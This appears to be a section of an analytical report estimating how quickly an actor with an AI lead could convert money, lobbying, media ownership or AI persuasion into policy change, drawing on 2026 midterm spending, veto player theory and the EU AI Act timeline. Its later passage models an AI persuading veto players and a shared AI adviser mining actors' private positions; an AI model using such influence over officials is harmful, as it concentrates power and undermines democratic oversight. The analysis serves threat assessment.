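Berlusconi, Macron and Zelensky are famous because they won, so their cases can't show how often such attempts succeed. The Netherlands gives a rough idea, because a party there needs only about 0.7% of the vote to win a seat. In the 2021 election, 37 parties stood. All 13 that had won seats at the previous election did so again. Of the other 24, most of them new or very small, 20 won nothing, a failure rate of 83%, and the remaining four won eight of the 150 seats between them. The failure rate must be much higher for parties trying to win a national government rather than a single seat.

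A well-known founder improves a new party's odds, at least for a while. Pieter Omtzigt, a popular member of the Dutch parliament, founded New Social Contract in August 2023, and it won 20 seats three months later. It joined the government in July 2024 and lost all its seats in October 2025.

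## How money becomes political influence, and how long it takes

The outsiders who won office within a year already had fame, a television company or a government position. Someone with a lead in AI may have none of these but will probably have money, which can pay for election advertising, lobbyists or a media company. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are a good test of how much political influence advertising can bring, because AI executives and investors were among the largest donors.

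### Campaign spending in the 2026 midterms

Most of this money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend without limit but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. They mainly buy advertising, though they pay more than candidates for broadcast advertisements (Scher, 2026, *The Republican Plan to Buy the Election Got Too Expensive*). The money can move within a day. In September Elon Musk gave the main Republican Senate super PAC $75 million and then $83 million. Each time, the group passed on the same sum the next day to a committee supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate who lost the Senate race in Texas (Barrett, *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*).

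Turning money into seats took the AI industry much longer. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded largely by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light federal regulation that overrides state AI laws. Its rival Public First, backed by the AI company Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Their biggest fight came ten months after the launch, and the winners of the November 2026 general election take their seats in January 2027, 17 months after the launch. A twelve-month lead starting at the launch would have ended before that election.

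| Spender | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won |
| Public First | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 won |
| Fairshake (cryptocurrency industry) | $154.5–166 million | 86 of 93 won, by its own count |
| America PAC (founded by Musk) | Nearly $87 million on federal races | 3 won, 29 lost, 12 undecided the next morning |

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. He lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal filings to calculate that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from all the groups that favoured regulation and $8 million from Leading the Future. NDTV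 Profit attributed $15 million of the pro-Bores money to Public First. Adding Leading the Future's $8 million gives $23 million for the two networks, about $2 million more than Sledge's total, perhaps because the sources counted different costs.

Leading the Future gained little in policy from Bores's defeat, because Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation. Rogelberg noted that Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The race also cost the network a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman dropped because OpenAI employees objected so strongly.

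The network's largest spending on a competitive general election race supported Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported over $2 million in spending to support her, but that counts only one arm of the network. The morning after the vote, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put the total at nearly $4.1 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported $4.8 million for two linked super PACs. The difference between the last two figures probably comes from late filings, since Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, wrote that the money arrived in the final weeks.

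National totals also differ. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and similar groups, while Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional seats. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, explains that donations, super PAC funds and election spending are the same money at different stages, so adding them together would count it more than once. The two networks' own figures sum to $117 million, but they probably include state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, and other costs that the $79 million omits.

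Musk spent far more than either network. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, counted $445.6 million up to 14 October, and other tallies reach $474 million. Barrett calculated that $474 million was about 0.05% of Musk's wealth. Someone that rich will probably run out of useful ways to spend money on an election before running out of money.

### Why win rates do not measure effect

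A super PAC's effect on a race is the candidate's chance of winning with its money minus the chance without it. Its win rate doesn't measure this effect because it leaves out the chance without the money. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance. It can expect about 43 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future, which spread much of its money over safe seats, had 41 winners.

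White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, applied this reasoning to Fairshake, which had claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Eighteen coin tosses would produce at least ten heads about 41% of the time. About half of Fairshake's money backed the losing side, including some $55 million spent to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate for Ohio. Spending by other crypto groups brought the total for that race to about $64 million.

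A poor record doesn't prove that the money was useless either. Donors send the most money to candidates in trouble, who are more likely to lose with or without it. The national mood also moves many races in the same direction. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* listed rising prices, the war with Iran and Trump's low approval among the reasons for the Republican losses. Holzman's *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap* reported that the Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, a super PAC that set out to punish Republicans who had voted against clean-energy subsidies, expected to win 12 or 13 of its 18 races. Its better record may show only that it opposed the unpopular party.

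Experiments give better evidence, because researchers choose at random who receives the campaign's message. In *The Minimal Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the change faded before polling day. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. In an earlier experiment, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised when and how heavily advertisements for the governor of Texas ran in different parts of the state. Support for him rose while the advertisements were on air and had largely fallen back about a week later.

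Advertising therefore acts within days, and its effect fades even faster than the effect of the AI conversations described earlier. Most of the delay comes from raising the money and waiting for the vote. Crypto groups had their best results in primaries, where White found that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive contests backed winners. That fits the experiments, though it has the same weakness as any win rate. Leading the Future might have done better to concentrate on a few open primaries, but a handful of new members would not be enough to pass a law.

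### Threats to spend

A super PAC might influence legislators before it spends anything. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". A threat takes a day to announce and reaches every legislator at once. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan model an interest group that can threaten to fund the opponent of any candidate who refuses to support it. If the candidate gives in, the group keeps its money, so its visible donations understate its influence.

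A simplified version shows when such a threat should work. Let *q* be the chance that the group targets a legislator who defies it, *d* the fall in that legislator's chance of re-election if it does, and *b* the fall caused by siding with the group against the voters. Legislators who care only about re-election give in if

q × d > b

Suppose the group would target one opponent in ten and cut each target's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Defying the group then lowers a politician's chance of re-election by 2 points on average. That is enough for the group to win on a technical question that few voters follow, where *b* is close to zero, but not on one where siding with the industry would lower the politician's chance by 5 points.

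The crypto industry's record fits this fairly well. It spent about $40 million against Brown in 2024, and after he lost, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". By July 2025, eight months after the election, Congress had passed the law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar, and 18 Democratic senators had voted for it. But the industry had also helped to elect dozens of its supporters, and the president wanted the law too, so fear of the super PAC may be only part of the reason it passed.

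The threat then failed on a more important bill. On 15 September 2026, the Clarity Act, which would have set rules for the whole crypto market, received 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate. Freedom Bunker's *They're F**ked* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks, the two Democrats who had supported it in committee in May, both voted no. A crypto super PAC had spent $10 million to help elect Gallego in 2024. Neither senator faces the voters again until 2030, so any threat to their seats is remote. Six days after the vote, Fairshake announced that it would spend $30 million against Brown, but Brown won, which has made the next threat less credible.

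The problem is harder for AI companies, because voters care more about AI than about stablecoins. Research that Rogelberg cited in June ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. In the November exit poll reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. The exit poll question named data centres and asked about one subject at a time, which must explain some of the difference. Still, opponents of the industry could now use its money against the candidates it backed, as Annie Andrews did in South Carolina by calling Graham "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. In Montana, more than 65% of voters backed a ban on corporate money in state campaigns, according to the Sunrise Movement's *Youth Vote Delivers Historic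 Victories in Michigan and Nationwide*.

The backlash changed how the networks behaved. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, which it could use for new threats before the next election. The network may also try to make its spending less visible. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised Sledge's analysis, reported that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware.

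Legislators have had only a month to change their conduct, and the new Congress has not yet met. The clearest sign of a change so far concerns the FRONTIER Act, which two House members, one from each party, introduced in July. It would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, its Democratic sponsor Lori Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may have wanted this all along and proposed it then because her party had just won control of both chambers.

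Other Democrats have promised subpoenas and investigations. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also described a dispute over whether to create a special committee on AI, which some incoming committee leaders oppose because it would take work away from them. Even politicians the industry helped have distanced themselves from it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

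### Lobbying

A company can lobby without waiting for an election. It hires people who know the relevant officials to arrange meetings, supply information and draft laws. The first meeting may take only days or weeks to arrange. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting. A randomly chosen third of the offices were told that the people attending were donors, and the rest that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told to expect donors.

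Much of what a lobbyist sells is a personal connection. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator fell by 24% when that senator left office, although they presumably knew as much about policy as before. AI could do the drafting and research much faster, but it would not replace these relationships. Hiring people who already have them takes a company far less time than building its own.

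Changing policy takes longer than getting a meeting with officials. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues on which people were lobbying the US government. On about 60% of them, policy had not changed after four years. The side with more money did not reliably win, and those defending existing policy had a large advantage. An AI company should therefore find it easier to prevent regulation than to get a new law passed within a year.

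Some estimates of the financial return on lobbying are very high. In *Measuring Rates of Return on Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) estimated that companies saved $220 in tax for each dollar they spent lobbying for a tax break passed in 2004. It briefly let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. A bill for the tax break had come before Congress in early 2003, so the lobbying took well over a year to succeed.

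The calculation attributes the whole tax saving to lobbying, which assumes Congress would not have passed the law without it. If the law had an even chance of passing anyway, the return would be half as large. The calculation also covers only a campaign that succeeded. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) examined universities that lobbied for grants written into the federal budget, including many that got little or nothing. Each dollar spent on lobbying brought in $11 to $17 if the university's senator sat on the committee that allocates the money, and $20 to $36 if its House member sat on the equivalent committee. The return for other universities was about zero.

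Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) also included failures, but in a different way. She collected all the energy policies before Congress in 2007 and 2008, along with the lobbying on each side, and estimated how much lobbying spending changed a policy's chance of becoming law. The change was very small, but the average return was over 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

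For example, suppose a policy is worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points. The expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130%. But the company would need about 217 such campaigns to expect one extra success. A large company with many interests can keep lobbying for decades, but someone with a short AI lead who needs one particular law can't rely on such a small increase in its chance of passing, even if the average return is high.

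The economist Gordon Tullock first asked in 1972 why companies buy so little political influence if the returns are so high. Federal lobbying costs over $4 billion a year, less than 0.1% of what the federal government spends. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued that donations mostly don't buy policy. They reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress, and in three out of four cases the donations had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

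That explains donations by individuals better than it explains lobbying, which companies do for profit. The high returns to lobbying are averages, and the next dollar may earn much less, because a few lobbyists can already reach every official who matters and officials have limited time. Companies also leave lobbying to their competitors when a law would benefit the whole industry. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, some influence also comes from threats that cost nothing when they succeed. If limited access to officials is the main reason companies don't spend more, someone with an AI lead who spent ten times as much on lobbying would get much less than ten times the influence.

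### Buying an audience

Someone who buys a media company gets an existing audience and the power to choose its editors. The purchase usually takes months, because shareholders have to agree and regulators often have to approve. Sinclair, a conservative American owner of local television stations, announced on 21 April 2017 that it would buy the stations of a smaller company, Bonten. It took control on 1 September, about four and a half months later. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared the Bonten stations' news transcripts with those of other stations in the same areas. They found that before the end of 2017, the Bonten stations were covering more national and less local politics, and their coverage had moved to the right.

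Musk's purchase of Twitter took longer. He made his offer on 14 April 2022, tried to withdraw it in July and took over on 27 October. He restored Donald Trump's account 23 days later. In both cases the sale took most of the time, and the new owner changed what people saw soon after taking control. A regulator can also stop a sale. Sinclair agreed in May 2017 to buy the much larger Tribune Media, but the Federal Communications Commission sent the deal to a formal hearing 14 months later, and Tribune then abandoned it.

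Changing votes takes much longer than changing content. Fox News, a conservative cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns earlier than in others. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used this difference to compare more than 9,000 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had received Fox. An effect of that size could decide a very close election, but it took up to four years to appear.

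The effect then seems to have grown. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Martin and Ali Yurukoglu estimated Fox's effect using the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable system. Their model implies that without Fox the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. Some of that growth came from Fox reaching more homes. The 2008 figure is less certain than the comparison of towns because it depends on many assumptions about how viewers choose channels and change their views. In *How Does Local TV News Change Viewers' Attitudes?* (2022), Matthew Levendusky found that people in areas with a Sinclair station approved less of President Obama and were less likely to vote for the Democratic presidential candidate.

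Berlusconi's television channels took even longer to affect votes. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared Italian towns that received his network early in the 1980s with those that received it later. The channels showed almost no news in those first years, but the early towns still gave his party almost one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, about a decade afterwards, which nobody could have planned for a particular election.

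The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience and can change the chatbot's answers in days, while buying a media outlet takes months. But users can leave. Berlusconi's return to power in 2001 gave his coalition influence over Italian public television, and the news there moved to the right. Durante and Knight found in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012) that some left-wing viewers switched to a public channel that had stayed closer to their views. The stations Sinclair bought lost only a few viewers, so many people didn't notice the change or didn't mind.

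## How many actors must agree before policy changes

Money or a persuasive AI may win over a minister or a handful of legislators, but a law usually needs the agreement of several people and bodies. In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before a policy can change. Some get this power from the constitution, such as the US president, House and Senate. Others, he explains, are parties in a coalition government, which needs the votes of each party in it.

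### An example on one line

Suppose three veto players disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal points, or preferred policies, are 2, 4 and 7, and each favors whichever policy is closer to their own. The existing policy is at 5. The player at 2 would accept anything below 5, the player at 4 anything between 3 and 5, and the player at 7 anything between 5 and 9. The first two would accept only a lower number and the third only a higher one, so no change is acceptable to all three.

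Now suppose that events push the existing policy to 10, perhaps because new technology brings thousands of harmless products under an old rule. The players at 2 and 4 would accept anything lower than 10, and the player at 7 would accept anything between 4 and 10. All three therefore prefer every policy between 4 and 10 to the existing one. Tsebelis calls this range the winset of the status quo. If the lowest ideal point is *a*, the highest is *b* and the existing policy is *q*, its width is

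- 2(*q* − *b*) if *q* is above *b*
- 0 if *q* lies between *a* and *b*
- 2(*a* − *q*) if *q* is below *a*

The player at 4 doesn't appear in the formula, and adding twenty more players between 2 and 7 would make no difference either. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, says the players at the ends "absorb" the ones between them. A new player at 9 would matter, because with the existing policy at 10, the acceptable range would shrink to between 8 and 10.

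Whoever makes the proposal can choose any policy in the range. With the existing policy at 10, the player at 7 would propose 7, while the player at 2 would propose something just above 4. The wider the range, the more there is to gain from influencing the person who writes the proposal.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, predicted that policy becomes harder to change as veto players (the actors who must agree to a change) become more numerous, further apart in their policy preferences and more united internally. Internal unity matters because a divided chamber may contain a majority for some small change that its typical member would reject. The theory addresses whether policy can change, but doesn't directly predict how long a change will take.

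### Tests of the theory

Tsebelis's own test covered 75 significant labour laws in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991, and found that governments passed fewer of them when their parties were further apart politically. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) used a much larger sample of about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. For all types of government taken together, the distance between the parties made no detectable difference. It mattered only in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that lose their majority if any one party leaves. In these, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the distance rose from its lowest to its highest value.

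This pattern makes sense, because a coalition with more parties than it needs can outvote one of them, and a minority government depends on opposition parties that a count of cabinet members omits. The theory may therefore be right about how vetoes work but misidentify who holds them. This makes it harder to use in advance, since someone planning to influence a government must first work out which parties hold a veto. Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced three or four more reforms in a year of recession, which fits the example in which events push the existing policy to 10.

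A government can pass fewer reforms without taking longer over each one. In *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, Däubler measured how long parliaments in Belgium, Germany and Britain took over bills on welfare benefits between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. Bills from the governing parties' members of parliament took longer when the government had more parties, when those parties were further apart, or when the opposition controlled a second chamber that had to approve the bill. None of these delayed bills from the cabinet, and 96% of cabinet bills passed, compared with 25% of the others. Däubler attributes this to cabinets settling their disputes before they send a bill to parliament. Some of the delay probably happens at that earlier stage, where it is much harder to measure.

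### Chambers, courts, regions and alliances

In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to a law, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Senators can also block a final vote on most bills until a supermajority, usually three-fifths, votes to limit debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. From January 2027, a new federal law on AI will need the support of a Democratic House, 60 senators and a Republican president.

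A second chamber adds a veto player only if it has both the power and a reason to block legislation. The House of Lords can delay most British bills by about a year but can't stop them. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, can block some federal laws, but this matters only when parties outside the federal coalition hold the deciding votes there. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) use evidence from 21 democracies to argue that institutions with the same formal veto can restrict lawmaking to very different degrees. Governments also find ways around a veto. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a right-wing French government, the government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not block.

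Courts usually act after a decision and can undo it. President Biden announced in August 2022 that he would cancel some student debt, and the Supreme Court struck the plan down ten months later, before it had cancelled anyone's debt. But courts and officials can also change policy when legislators are deadlocked. In the example with the existing policy at 5, suppose a regulator reinterprets the law and moves policy to 3. The player at 7 would want to reverse this, but the player at 2 would refuse. Someone who persuades the regulator can therefore change policy without persuading any of the three veto players.

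In a federation, a veto may belong to a regional body that few outsiders have considered, and a planner who counts only national governments would miss it. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, refused to let Belgium sign a trade agreement between the EU and Canada that had taken years to negotiate. Wallonia gave way about two weeks later, after winning extra assurances.

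Alliances that decide by consensus can act only as fast as their slowest member. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and 28 of the 30 members had ratified its membership by early October. Turkey and Hungary did not ratify until early 2024, so Sweden joined that March, almost 22 months after applying. In 1987, the Single European Act reduced this problem for much of the EU's legislation by letting ministers decide by qualified majority instead of unanimously. Tsebelis credits the change with allowing hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years.

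### From proposal to law

Important American laws can pass within months. In *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process*, Hughes and Carlson (2015) counted the days from a bill's introduction to its final passage, or to the end of the two-year Congress if it failed. In *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower when government is divided*, they report that across more than 2,200 important bills between 1949 and 2010, divided control of government added about 60 days on average. Divided control made a difference only when the parties were at least moderately polarised.

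The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, took 187 days from introduction to signature while his party controlled both chambers of Congress. The debate had begun long before the bill was introduced, so the whole process took longer. President Trump's 2017 tax law took 50 days, helped by a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority.

The bigger obstacle in the United States is that most bills never pass. The 2019–2021 Congress enacted 2% of the 16,601 bills and resolutions its members introduced, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress*. Most bills that pass the House still fail. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) found that 28% of the bills the House passed between 2017 and 2023 became law on their own, and another 7–12% became law as part of larger packages. More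 than half died in the Senate without a committee hearing.

An additional veto may not always prevent or delay reform. *Divided we reform?*, a study of welfare policy between 1978 and 2010, found that US states were about 25% more likely to adopt a reform under divided government, possibly because the governor and the two chambers competed over policy.

In the EU's ordinary legislative procedure (OLP), the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both accept a proposal from the Commission. During the 2019–2024 term, laws took an average of 17 months if agreed at first reading and 39 months if agreed at second reading, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). Its *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 86% passed at first reading, so the overall average was about 20 months. Negotiators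 from the three institutions held 973 meetings, called trilogues, to work out deals.

The law requires few of those months. National parliaments normally get eight weeks to examine a proposal, but the first reading has no other minimum length and no deadline. AI could speed up drafting, translation and legal checks. The time saved is uncertain because nobody has measured how much of the 17 months goes on this work and how much on waiting for governments to give way.

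### The EU AI Act

The EU's main law on AI took more than twice as long as the average first reading, and the technology changed during the negotiations. The Commission proposed the law 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and the Council settled its position six days after that release. The Parliament then added duties for the general-purpose models behind such products. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for those models shortly before the final deal.

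| Date | Step | Full months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | 25 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 31 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval | 37 |
| 1 August 2024 | Law enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 |
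| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most duties on high-risk systems | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for those duties | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products | 87 |

The last two dates come from a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The National Law Review reported that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original high-risk duties were due to begin. The same institutions took just over eight months to postpone part of the AI Act, after taking 39 months to bring the Act into force.

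The omnibus was a narrower law, which must explain some of the difference. The deadline probably helped too, because the duties would start even if the institutions failed to agree, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In the example's terms, the existing policy was about to jump away from what many of the veto players wanted, so they had more changes to choose from.

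Someone with a twelve-month AI lead might get a change like the omnibus passed, but would have little chance of both proposing and passing a law like the AI Act in that time. Even a law that passed might have little effect before the lead ended. The AI Act's first bans, for example, applied six months after it entered into force.

### Regimes with one veto player

A ruler who needs nobody else's agreement can change policy immediately. In July 2021 the Chinese government barred companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Shares in New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost more than half their value in a day. A democracy could hardly have dismantled a large legal industry so abruptly unless one party controlled all the vetoes.

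Tsebelis counts Britain and Greece as democracies with a single veto player (an actor who must agree before policy changes) when one party has a majority, while Italy and the United States have many. He adds that policy in a country with one veto player can be unstable but won't necessarily be, because the government may choose not to change it. The number of veto players is therefore a better guide to how fast policy can change than whether a country is democratic.

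A ruler who can change policy in a day can break a promise just as quickly. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the English Crown could borrow far more after the revolution of 1688 because it now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. Tsebelis cites Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment where the political system could not change the economic rules. An AI company that won a dictator's favour might get land, electricity and permits within days, but would have little protection if he changed his mind or a rival gained influence over him.

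Autocrats also face constraints that their constitutions don't mention. Rory Truex found in *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2020) that nearly half of the laws in China's legislative plans missed their planned dates under Hu Jintao, and about 12% took more than ten years. One likely cause, which Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described in *Policy Making in China* (1988), is that ministries and provinces often have the same rank, so none can give the others orders, and projects wait while they bargain. Top leaders can settle these disputes, but they have time for only a few.

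Members of a military government may have real vetoes. Robert Barros showed in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) that Chile's junta after 1973 made laws by unanimous agreement among the commanders of the army, navy, air force and police. General Pinochet, who was both president and army commander, still needed the other three to agree. Autocrats without a formal junta also have to fear their colleagues. Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, according to Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012).

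These constraints make it hard for outsiders to estimate the conversion time for autocracies. Someone who has persuaded the ruler may discover only later that a general or a provincial party chief also had to agree.

### What persuasion adds

Suppose a law needs the agreement of five actors, and an AI has an 80% chance of persuading each of them, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the AI would probably fail even though it is likely to persuade any one actor. To have an 80% chance of persuading all five, it would need about a 96% chance with each.

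The result depends on how success is spread across the five actors. The next table shows the result for different spreads, all with an average 80% chance of persuading an actor in one attempt.

| Assumption | Chance that all five agree |
|---|---|
| 80% for each, independently | 33% |
| 95% for four actors and 20% for the fifth, independently | 16% |
| One shared adviser; half the time all five respond alike, otherwise independently | 56% |
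| One shared adviser; all five always respond alike | 80% |
| 80% for each, independently, with a second attempt at anyone who refused | 82% |

The second row is probably closer to most real disputes than the first, because actors have reasons for refusing. In the example with the existing policy at 5, the players at 2 and 4 already support moving it to 4. Only the player at 7 opposes the change, so the AI would have to shift that player's ideal point below 4.5. Being more persuasive with the other two would not help.

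The last row assumes that people who refuse once may well agree if asked again, so trying again raises the total sharply. This may be true of a busy official who misunderstood a proposal, but it is less likely to be true of a party leader whose voters would lose their jobs. The actors must also stay persuaded until they have all voted, and the persuasive effects of AI conversations measured so far shrink a good deal within weeks.

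If one AI advises all five actors, their decisions are no longer independent, because the same argument or the same error reaches everyone. This makes it more likely that all five will agree, even if the AI is no more persuasive with any one of them. It also raises the chance of persuading nobody, from about 0.03% with independent advisers to 20% if all five always respond alike.

Blocking a law is much easier than passing one, because any one of the actors who must agree can stop it. An AI with an 80% chance of persuading each of five independent actors to refuse would almost certainly persuade at least one. Each additional veto player therefore helps someone with an AI lead who mainly wants to prevent regulation, but hinders someone who needs a new law, such as one granting emergency powers or public money for factories.

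An AI might do better by changing the proposal than by persuading the players. With the existing policy at 5 on a single line, no move benefits all three players, but adding a second issue can make a compromise possible. If each player loses one point of satisfaction for every unit between the policy and their ideal point, moving the policy from 5 to 4 gives the players at 2 and 4 one point each and takes one point from the player at 7. If the law also pays for a research centre that gives 1.5 points to the player at 7 and takes 0.4 points from each of the others, the player at 7 gains 0.5 points overall and the other two gain 0.6 each.

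Legislators already make many deals of this kind. Volden and Wiseman found that the number of Senate bills that became law inside larger packages rose from 36 in the 2017–2019 Congress to 102 in the 2021–2023 Congress. The EU's omnibus similarly combined relief for companies with a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. An AI would contribute most where the possible trades are too numerous or too technical for human negotiators to notice.

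As in coalition talks, the five actors would probably hide what they would accept. A single adviser trusted by all five might learn this from their private conversations and could suggest in days a deal that would otherwise take months. But each actor would then have good reason to worry about what the adviser was telling the other four, and to hire their own adviser.

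## How crises shorten political decisions

The bargaining that holds up a law for years sometimes ends within days of a shock. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. In his account, a policy changes when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a proposal ready and political leaders are willing to act. These conditions usually develop separately, and a proposal may wait years before anyone in power wants it. When all three coincide, there is a short period, called a policy window, in which legislators may adopt a waiting proposal. A crisis supplies the problem and often the willingness but not the proposal, so people with a favourite measure keep it ready and present it as the answer to whatever goes wrong.

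Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a similar pattern over longer periods. Their *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes how US policy on nuclear power and other subjects stayed much the same for decades and then changed abruptly. Leaders can attend to only a few issues at once, so specialists who benefit from existing policy are left to run most of the others. Baumgartner and Jones later found that yearly changes in federal spending include far more tiny ones, and more very large ones, than a bell curve would predict. According to *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003), this pattern is stronger in institutions where decisions are harder to reach. A country with many veto players may therefore change policy less often but more drastically, and its average delay would be a poor guide to how fast it can act in a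 crisis.

### From event to law

| Event | Days until the government sent a draft to parliament | Days from draft to law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 (USA PATRIOT Act) | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 (US bank rescue) | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| World Health Organization declares a pandemic, 11 March 2020 (UK Coronavirus Act) | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The Justice Department could send Congress a long anti-terrorism draft on 19 September 2001 because much of it repeated earlier proposals. Officials had sought several of the surveillance powers in the 1990s, and Congress had rejected some of them. The House Judiciary Committee narrowed the draft and approved it 36 to 0, but on 12 October the House leadership replaced the committee's text with one closer to what the administration wanted, and the House voted the same day. The final version passed the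 House 357 to 66 on 24 October and the Senate 98 to 1 the next day. President Bush signed it on 26 October.

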